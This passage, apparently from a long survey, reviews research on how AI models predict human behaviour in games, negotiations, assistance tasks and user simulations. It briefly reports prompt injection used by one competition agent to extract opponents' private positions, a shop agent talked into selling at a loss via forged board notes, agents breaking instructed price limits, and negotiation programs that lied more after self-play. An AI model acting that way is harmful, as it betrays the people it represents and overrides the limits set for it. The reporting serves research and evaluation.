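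To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's next move. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a more detailed model of the opponent than the best program for people, and it also took account of what other moves would have earned. A program can predict a player's choices without working the way the player does, so these differences are only a plausible explanation of the models' success.

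The opponents were also simpler than people, who may change their habits when they start to lose. Still, the leading models can learn from an opponent's moves over hundreds of rounds. In a single game against a stranger, they have to rely on what they already expect of people.

### Predicting people and using the prediction

Huang and colleagues tested separately whether models know how people play and whether they play that way themselves. They had each model play single rounds of seven economic games many times, then asked it what share of people would choose each option. The first two columns of figures below show how far the model's own choices and its predictions were from the human choices, averaged over the games on a scale of 0 to 100. Even a fresh sample of the same people would differ from the original human choices by about 2.

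| Model | Distance of its own choices | Distance of its description | Guessing contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.6 | 8.7 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 17% |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 4% |

The general-purpose models in the table described human play three to four times as accurately as they reproduced it. They were told to play the games, not to imitate people, so this difference is not necessarily a failure. But knowing how people play should help in the guessing contests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol won fewer of them than GPT-4.1 despite giving the best descriptions of all the models. The comparison is rough because the descriptions cover several games and the contests only one, but it suggests that some models can describe how people play without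 making full use of that information when they compete.

Researchers trained Centaur-70B, in the last row, on records of psychology experiments. Its choices resembled people's more closely than the other models' choices did, yet it won only 4% of the contests. Even a perfect imitation of people would win only as often as an average person. To do better, a model has to predict the other players' choices and choose a best response to them.

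Better instructions have not reliably made models more human-like. Gao and colleagues asked models playing the 11–20 game to think step by step, to take a deep breath and to treat the task as important for someone's career, but the largest models' answers hardly changed. Giving the models examples of human choices, in the instructions or through further training, brought their answers slightly closer to people's. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on published results of the same game reproduced the human pattern. Because of that training, Gao and colleagues doubt that it would do as well elsewhere. Centaur, trained on many other experiments, did not reproduce the pattern.

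Training on a wider range of human choices is more promising. Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers, then tested them on people whose data had been left out of training. The models' predictions of how a whole population would behave improved by 46% to 63%, but those for individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. A player in a single game with a stranger mostly needs population predictions, while an agent that deals with the same person repeatedly also needs individual ones.

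Success on one type of data may not carry over to another. Teo's review of the field mentions a 2025 project that trained models on responses from social science experiments and brought them 36% closer to the human responses than the model they started from. Four Socrates models from that project won only 2% to 8% of the guessing contests in BehaviorBench. Their fairly small size may explain some of this.

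A single model also tends to give much the same answer every time, while people's answers vary. The leading general-purpose models in BehaviorBench showed only 53% to 70% of the variation among people. In Teo's experiments, increasing a model's randomness spread its guesses around one level of reasoning but did not produce a mixture of levels. Combining models with different settings came closer to human variety. A developer who wants artificial partners that resemble a population will probably need several different models, much as Fictitious Co-Play trains its agent with many different partners.

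### What people expect of chatbots

People can misjudge language models too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average and a prize of £3. The students guessed 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 was 4% against students and 15% against the models.

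Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to it. Another four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, though any number would have worked if all three players chose it.

The students always played against people first, so some of the change may reflect practice. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several other versions of the game before the one used for the comparison. In those sessions, the average guess was only 4.1 points lower against the chatbots, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that people expect more rational play from chatbots is therefore only suggestive.

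The chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50. ChatGPT's stated reason was that 50 was likely to be close to the average of the three guesses, but it did not take two-thirds of that average, which would have given a guess of about 33.

The students who expected the chatbots to choose 0 were badly wrong, but they lost nothing by it. If two players guess 50 and the third guesses g, the target is

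2/3 × (50 + 50 + g) / 3 = 22.2 + 0.22g.

If the student guesses 0, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so the student wins the full £3. Any other guess below 50 would also win.

The same belief can lose a student money against better players. Suppose the two chatbots guess 16 and 22, roughly what Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o guessed against Nagel's students in the two-thirds game. If the student guesses 0, the target is 8.4, which is slightly closer to 16 than to 0, so the first chatbot wins. Any whole number from 2 to 15 would have won the student the prize. The student's belief is closer to the truth here than with the older chatbots, but it costs £3 instead of nothing. Against two models that always guess 0, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra seem to, the belief is correct, and 0 is the only guess that earns anything.

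## AI negotiators dealing with people

Negotiators can talk, make several offers and walk away, whereas players in the guessing game choose once, without talking, and have to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, people turn down money when an offer seems unfair. A real negotiation is harder to predict than that game because neither side knows what a deal is worth to the other.

A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. The range between the two limits is the zone of possible agreement, a standard term that Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) use in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, any price in between leaves both better off, and they have $40 to divide. Because the limits are private, two negotiators may miss a deal that would have suited both, or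 spend a long time looking for one that doesn't exist.

What negotiators say can reveal or misrepresent the worst deal they would accept. The right to walk away protects both sides because neither has to accept anything worse than no deal. Reputation matters when people expect to meet again. A seller who loses money by refusing a poor offer today may still benefit overall if the refusal leads to better offers later.

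### A final offer that is too low

Suppose an agent is buying a used desk worth $100 to the person it represents. The agent knows that a dealer has offered the seller $60, and there is time for only one more offer. If the agent assumes the seller cares only about money, it will offer $61 and expect to gain $39.

This seller dislikes being squeezed and won't accept less than $70, which is $10 more than the dealer's price. The seller rejects the agent's $61 offer, so the agent gains nothing. An offer of $70 would have gained the agent $30, so the wrong model costs it $30. The seller is also worse off, because the desk goes to the dealer for $60 instead of to the agent for $70. Self-play would not have exposed the problem, because a copy of the agent would have accepted $61.

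The same mistake costs much less when the agent is unsure of the seller's limit. Suppose the dealer's offer is equally likely to be any amount from $40 to $80. A seller who cares only about money accepts a price p in that range with probability (p − 40)/40. A seller who wants $10 more than the dealer's offer accepts a price p from $50 to $90 with probability (p − 50)/40.

| Agent's offer | Money-only seller accepts | Average gain | Seller who wants $10 more accepts | Average gain |
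|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 50% | $20.00 | 25% | $10.00 |
| $70 | 75% | $22.50 | 50% | $15.00 |
| $75 | 87.5% | $21.88 | 62.5% | $15.63 |
| $80 | 100% | $20.00 | 75% | $15.00 |
| $90 | 100% | $10.00 | 100% | $10.00 |

An agent that expects a money-only seller offers $70. If the seller actually wants $10 more than the dealer's offer, the agent earns $15 on average, only 63 cents less than it would with the best offer. The loss is small because the agent, unsure of the dealer's price, already offers more than the lowest price that might work, and most of the time this also covers the extra $10. If sellers wanted $30 more than the dealer's offer, $70 would earn nothing and $85 would earn $5.63. An agent is therefore most likely to lose a good deal when it knows the other side's finances well but understands their feelings poorly.

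Private limits also make a refusal hard to interpret. A seller who turns down $70 may have a better offer from someone else, may find the price insulting, or may be bluffing. Raising the offer is a good reply in the first two cases but a poor one if the seller is bluffing.

### Programs that bargained with people before language models

Sarit Kraus, Ya'akov Gal and their colleagues have tested negotiating programs with people since the 2000s. In 2008, Raz Lin, Kraus and others described an agent built for counterparts who are not fully rational and whose preferences are unknown. In two scenarios, it reached more agreements than people playing the same role, and in most cases its agreements were also better for its own side.

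An equilibrium agent can also do well with people. In 2017, Galit Haim, Gal, Bo An and Kraus reported experiments in the United States, Israel and China with a market game in which two service providers compete for one customer. An agent playing its equilibrium strategy did better than people in the customer role in all three countries, but not in the provider role. The equilibrium contracts favoured the customer, and human customers sometimes behaved irrationally, which made the provider's calculations wrong. An equilibrium agent thus seems safer in a strong bargaining position, where it depends less on the other side calculating correctly.

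Evidence from eBay suggests that firm bargaining can get better results. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Backus and others of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. They also describe agents that Green and Plunkett trained in 2022 on past eBay transactions, which outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. These agents had learned from the transactions how far they could push, which the agent buying the desk had only assumed.

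### Self-play in a negotiation game

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced Deal or No Deal, a game for teaching programs to negotiate in English. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items and can score at most 10 points. After talking, the players separately submit the items they want, and if their claims conflict, both score nothing.

Lewis and colleagues trained their programs on human dialogues and by self-play. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) describes how self-play can gradually make a program's language incomprehensible to people, even if the program starts with human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues ran into this problem, so they kept alternating self-play with training on the human dialogues. Self-play also made their programs lie more often.

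Liao and colleagues returned to the game with a language model, GPT-3.5, and at first gave it no examples of how to play. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained it further on the dialogues that scored above average. They also collected 1,175 games in which 60 paid crowdworkers played with versions from different stages of training, earning a bonus of 20 cents for each point.

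The team used the original rules, under which each player keeps their own points, and a cooperative version in which both receive the sum. Two copies playing perfectly would average 7.5 points under the original rules and 15 in the cooperative version.

| | With a copy, before training | With a copy, after | With people, before training | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, original rules | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
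| Score, cooperative version | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Agreements, original rules | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Agreements, cooperative version | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Self-play looks better in these results than in those from Hanabi, but the model had not become much better at negotiating. Dividing the scores under the original rules by the agreement rates gives roughly 6 points per agreement in all four columns, so almost all the improvement came from reaching more agreements. The model had learned to follow the rules and to stop inventing items or contradicting itself, and the share of messages with such inconsistencies fell from 27% to 6%. These skills help with any partner, so they carried over to people.

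Some of what the model learned by playing copies of itself did not carry over to people. In the cooperative version, its score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. After ten rounds, 90% of games between copies ended in a division that neither player could improve on without hurting the other, but only 38% of games with people did. The model's cooperative dialogues had also grown much longer. People, unlike copies, sometimes skipped parts of long messages and then submitted claims that did not match.

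Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to develop private habits. They also suggest that a language model may be harder to pull away from ordinary English because it learned from text by many people. Neither explanation settles what would happen with much longer training.

A small amount of human data worked about as well as all ten rounds of self-play. After training on 300 human games from the 2017 project, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people under the original rules. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. In the driving experiments described earlier, a little human data also improved self-play considerably.

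The researchers also tried a zero-sum version, in which each player's score is their own points minus the other's. The model learned to reach agreements with a copy of itself but routinely failed to reach any with people in early trials, and it did not improve against GPT-4. A failed negotiation scores 0, and since either player can refuse to agree, 0 is also the value of the game. An agent can therefore guarantee itself that value by never agreeing to anything.

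Bergemann and colleagues found that learning from self-play can make an agent hold out for too much. They trained two small Qwen3 models on negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. The training roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but reduced the number of deals they closed. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the lost deals but reversed some of the increase in share. No people took part, so the best balance between share and deals closed could differ with human counterparts.

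### A language model against business students

The best current test of AI negotiators with people uses exercises from a business school's negotiation course. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at the end of the course negotiate with GPT-5, a 2025 model. Each negotiation lasted at most six rounds.

In one exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5 and bargained only over the price. In the 68 completed deals that the researchers analysed, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the available gain and the students 39.7%. The difference was significant both for GPT-5 alone and for a version with extra software that tracked the other side's interests and planned tactics.

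These shares exclude failed negotiations. About 92% of negotiations ended in a deal, so counting failures as zero would lower GPT-5's average to roughly 56%, still well ahead of the students. GPT-5 always bought from the students, so some of its lead may come from being the buyer rather than from better bargaining.

In a second exercise, students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5, covering seven issues such as salary and location. Negotiators could gain by giving way on issues that mattered more to the other side, and the students had just been taught how to make such trades. The students' share averaged 53.8% in the 40 deals analysed, and GPT-5 got the rest, but the difference was not significant. All the students faced the version with the extra software.

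GPT-5 clearly did not make the mistake in the desk example often enough to spoil its results, but these experiments can't show how much it lost by misjudging people. A buyer who got a 60% share might have been able to get 70%, or might have closed more deals by asking for less.

Zhu and colleagues also compared pairs of students with pairs of identical models on another job negotiation. The students achieved 87% of the maximum joint gain, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%. As in Hanabi, an agent's score with a copy of itself is a poor guide to its score with people.

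### Agents on both sides

Most of the large studies have no human negotiators. In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). The numbers match those of a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues published in April, in which five models from 2025 bought and sold 600 items.

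OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at three times its reservation price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then came down faster than they did. It closed 96% of the deals that were possible and kept 77% of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It kept only 24% of the gain and closed the fewest deals, 86%.

A person who hears an opening price of three times the seller's limit may leave. The models in the tournament were less likely to be put off, and such a price was to be expected because their instructions recommended aggressive opening offers. The tournament shows that o3 was good at bargaining with other models that had the same instructions, but not that its opening prices would work with human customers in a shop.

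People seem to bargain differently from language models. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares human negotiations over a house with negotiations between copies of four small OpenAI models. The buyer valued the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. The human data came from an earlier experiment, so people and models never negotiated with each other. The paper's abstract, which also covers several other settings, reports that people adjusted smoothly to the situation and worked out the other side's position, while the models opened at the extremes of the possible range and aimed for fixed points, whatever their bargaining power.

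*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on an MIT competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. Counterparts often walked away from one agent that had been told only winning mattered, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026).

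The benefit of warmth may carry over to people, because the models learned from human writing, in which people generally respond well to warmth. But another successful entry got opposing agents to reveal their private positions by hiding instructions in its messages that the models obeyed, a technique called prompt injection. This has no equivalent with a human reader, and a tournament score does not separate what an agent gained by such means from what it gained by good bargaining.

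Anthropic has run marketplaces among its own staff in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers of real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them in an online chat without consulting them again, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The company also ran extra versions of the market that gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively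 made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

The people in this market were the agents' clients, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Claude would treat a human opponent. It does show that people may not be able to tell from the results that their agent negotiated poorly. A person selling to an agent would probably find it at least as hard to tell whether the agent had taken advantage of them, since they would see only one price, with nothing to compare it to.

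A second market suggests that the agents' clients were harder to predict than their opponents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices gave away books, and each had an agent trade for one they would like. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs, while random guessing would agree on 50%. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, rather than because of how they traded.

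Companies already use AI negotiators for binding contracts. PYMNTS reports that those at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone handle more supplier deals than human teams could. A supplier may respond through a sales manager or its own program, and different evidence applies in each case. The number of contracts signed does not measure how well an agent understands people. A better test would give human buyers and the agent comparable groups of suppliers, then compare the deals each lost and the prices each got. It would also have to run long enough to show whether suppliers came back.

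### People who talk an agent into bad trades

An agent loses deals if it demands too much and accepts bad ones if it believes whatever people tell it. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius run a small shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. After the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

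Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when Anthropic moved the experiment to their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's December 2025 report. Nearly 70 journalists chatted with the agent and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it fake notes from a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. It also ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which ended up as gifts, and it finished more than $1,000 in debt.

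These customers probably valued entertaining stories more than cheap snacks. Ordinary shoppers might never try as hard, but a shop open to everyone has to deal with the few who do, and once one person finds an argument that works, others can copy it.

A better model of people would help the agent doubt a suspicious document. A simpler protection is to refuse any sale below cost. The worst a customer can then do in any one sale is leave the shop with no profit, whatever story the customer tells. Claudius gave up that guarantee each time it agreed to sell at a loss.

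Telling a model to observe a limit may not be enough. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, every agent had instructions never to accept a loss and to calculate its gain before deciding. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. GPT-4.1, when selling to o3, still sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases. Separate software that blocks any sale below cost would be more reliable, because customers cannot change its limit by arguing. It would have stopped the sales at a price of zero, but preventing the fish order would also have required a spending limit.

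## Assistants that misjudge the people they help

In Anthropic's book-trading market, the agents had more trouble working out what their own clients wanted than dealing with each other. An assistant is supposed to pursue its user's goal, but it has to infer much of it from what the user does. People make mistakes, overlook options and give in to temptation, so the assistant needs a model of how a person with a given goal would choose. If that model is wrong, the assistant may competently pursue something the user doesn't want.

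### Reading a goal from choices

Suppose a user regularly flies a route with a direct and a connecting flight at the same price, and takes the direct one 70% of the time. Under the logit formula, the odds of 7 to 3 equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is how much more the direct flight is worth to the user. Therefore

gap = ln(7/3) / β = 0.85 / β.

If the user's β is 1, the gap is 0.85. An assistant that assumes a β of 5 infers a gap of only 0.17, because someone that careful would almost never take the connecting flight if they clearly preferred the direct one. The opposite error makes a mild preference look strong. The table shows what each mistake costs when the direct flight becomes more expensive:

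| User's β | Real gap | Assumed β | Inferred gap | Extra price of direct flight | Assistant books | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Connecting | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Direct | 0.33 |

Watching more bookings at equal prices would not separate β from the gap, since every pair whose product is 0.85 predicts the same 70%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β can be estimated only with a calibration task, in which the assistant already knows what the person is trying to achieve.

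A wrong β does not change which flight the assistant thinks the user prefers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if people choose by the logit formula, an assistant with the wrong β still ranks all possible plans correctly. The damage in the example occurs because the assistant weighs the inferred gap against a price it measured separately.

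The proof assumes that the assistant knows exactly how often the user makes each choice. When the assistant has only a few observations, β also determines how confident it becomes. Suppose it knows that the gap is 1 but not which flight the user prefers, and then sees the user book a connecting flight once. If it assumes a β of 1, it is 73% sure that the user prefers connecting flights. If it assumes a β of 5, it is 99.3% sure and has little reason to ask, even if the user booked the flight by mistake.

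Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that this overconfidence matters. In simulated navigation tasks, assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a β, so they advise erring on the low side. That advice suits an assistant that only ranks plans, but it is less safe for one that also spends the user's money (see the second row of the table). Estimating β from a few calibration tasks made the inferred goals more accurate, including in a study with real people, whose mistakes were not purely random.

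### Assistance games

An assistance game describes the whole relationship between a user and an assistant, including the user's chance to correct the assistant and the assistant's chance to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a common-payoff game between a human and a robot. The payoff depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a set of goal parameters θ (theta) that only the human can see. The assistant starts with a prior belief about θ and updates it after each human action:

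P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ).

The middle term is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with goal θ would act that way. The assistant also uses this model to predict what the person will do next, so an error in it can lead the assistant both to infer the wrong goal and to choose a bad plan.

As in Hanabi, training both players together risks producing an assistant that misreads real people. When Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger assistance games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the simulated human learned to choose actions that taught the robot about the goal, and the robot learned to interpret them that way. A real user may just be doing the job, without trying to teach the robot anything.

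The problem is hard even with two ideal players. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The result prescribes a method for the human as well as the assistant, and ordinary users will not follow it.

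Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built the first large assistance game and tested the result with people. In a version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Each correct block earns the pair a point and each wrong one loses a point. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm mostly did nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and were penalized in training. *AssistanceZero* instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then searches for moves that look good given those predictions.

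They compared several human models, using recordings of five people building 18 houses. The last column measures how badly each model predicted people's actions when they built alone, so lower is better:

| Human model | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to earn points | 97% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Imitation of the recordings | 17% | 41% | 1.89 |
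| Imitation plus planning (piKL) | 44% | 75% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 42% | 80% | – |

The model trained only to earn points builds far faster than people and predicts their actions poorly. A model trained only to imitate people predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up, so it builds too slowly. Assistants trained with piKL, the method that helped in Diplomacy, worked best across the different simulated humans.

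An assistant trained with the piKL model built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the second's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than when building alone, and they particularly liked that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had made the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

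### When a small error ruins the inferred goal

Some errors in a human model distort the inferred goal much more than a wrong β does. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines assistants that are wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a user who wants the cheapest charger sees two, at $10 and $15, and buys the one at $10. An assistant that thinks the options cost $5 and $10 will conclude that the user prefers expensive chargers.

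Short-sightedness can mislead an assistant in a similar way. In a test described in *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward and miss a better one further away. An assistant that assumes the person plans far ahead but makes random errors infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good. Across the biases in that study, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself, because an assistant that knew the bias could allow for it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise shows that, under any of the standard models of human behaviour, an assistant can infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about how much people discount the future or how their actions affect the world.

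No human model will ever be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct one can lead an assistant to infer the wrong goal. Suppose an assistant sees someone set the thermostat to exactly 19.3 degrees. Thrifty people are drawn to that setting because their old thermostats had a mark there, but the assistant's model leaves this out. The model may predict everyone's behaviour almost perfectly and still miss that 19.3 is a strong sign of thrift. An arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred goal badly wrong if it falls on exactly the actions that the assistant observes.

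Hong and colleagues consider such coincidences unlikely and prove a more encouraging result for well-behaved cases:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

Here c measures how sharply people's choices distinguish one goal from another, and the error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in piKL. The bound requires choices to respond to goals in a regular way. For example, if liking chocolate more makes someone choose vanilla less often, liking chocolate even more must not make them choose vanilla more often again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this requirement.

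They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an assistant that assumed they were good pilots would infer the wrong location for the pad. The error in the inferred location shrank steadily as the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to a copy of the players.

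Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose a user values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, and the assistant infers 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee. The numbers are very close, but they rank the drinks in opposite order. Skalse and Abate instead compare how goals rank possible plans, and find that very mild errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the inferred goal. They study what an assistant can guarantee in every case, while Hong and colleagues tested a handful of plausible biases. A designer can therefore expect a better human model to help in many ordinary cases, but cannot treat good predictions as proof that the assistant has inferred the goal correctly.

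### Learning people's biases from data

An assistant could try to learn a person's bias together with their goal, instead of assuming a particular bias. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot determine both. Someone who always takes the direct flight may like direct flights and choose well, or may hate them and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict every booking equally well, so observing more bookings cannot show which is right. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either.

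The assistant therefore needs some assumption about how goals and choices are connected. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two. In one version, a neural network first learned how a simulated person plans from 7,000 tasks with known goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. In the other, the network knew none of the goals but started out assuming that the person was close to optimal, and adjusted from there. The 12 simulated people included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random noise. The score is how much of the maximum payoff an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goal:

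| What the assistant assumes or learns | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67% |
| Assumes noisy choice | 80% |
| Learns the bias from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learns the bias, starting from near-optimal choice | 86% |
| Learns the bias with no starting assumption | 3% |

The version in the last row illustrates the impossibility result. When the simulated person was optimal, it predicted 72% of actions in new mazes, more than any other method, but an agent pursuing the goal it inferred would have earned almost nothing.

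Learning the bias also had a drawback, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. For the five simulated people who were biased but not noisy, an exact planner that wrongly assumed they chose perfectly scored between 88% and 99%, better in every case than the network trained on known goals. The same planner scored only 9% with a person who was noisy but not biased. Shah and colleagues conclude that assistants will need both learning and built-in knowledge about human biases. They used no human data, and they assumed that each person has the same bias in every task, which may not be true of real people.

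### Language models in the role of the customer

Developers of chat assistants face the same problem on a larger scale. Testing every new version with people is slow and expensive, so they often have another language model play the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer from written instructions, such as to change a flight within a certain budget. It chats with the agent, which can look up and change records in a database. A program then checks whether the database matches the expected result.

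Testing one language model with another resembles self-play, especially when the same model plays both roles. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, completing 77.8% with the easiest one.

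The conversations suggest why. The figures are shares of the customer's messages:

| | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, while a person might just ask for help with a return. When something goes wrong, people complain, while simulated customers politely try something else. An agent tested only with simulated customers therefore gets little practice at asking for missing details or calming an annoyed person. These findings come from simple word counts, so they are better evidence of a general difference in manner than of how people react to a particular mistake.

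Better models do not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and neither do models trained to imitate users. With four of the models trained this way, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people, but probably because the models could not stay in their role as customers. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulated customers, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

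The automatic check has problems too. The human customers considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A language model that filled in the customers' questionnaire rated task completion lower than people did, but rated the experience much higher. An agent trained to score well on such measures could improve its score without serving people any better.

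Simulated users can make an agent look better than it is on some tasks and worse on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks, chosen by how often it had succeeded in five runs with a copy of itself playing the user. There were three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so its average success rate with the simulated user was 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was similar, at 45.2%, but the results for particular groups of tasks differed more. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with its copy, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

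Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be luck, since a task can fail five times in a row and still succeed on the sixth. Luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged 68% over all the retail tasks, so new runs of tasks chosen for their 60% success rate should, if anything, have succeeded slightly more often. With only three tasks at each level, the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

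The match also varied between groups of people. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Testing with a single simulated user would not reveal any of these differences.

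Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the failures with people, who more often misunderstood something or only partly followed instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would focus too much on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused users. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then checking whether the ranking of agents holds with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

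### Training on approval

An assistant with an accurate model of its users can still harm them if its training rewards something other than their goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chat assistants, people rate answers and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that people approve of, including those they approve of by mistake.

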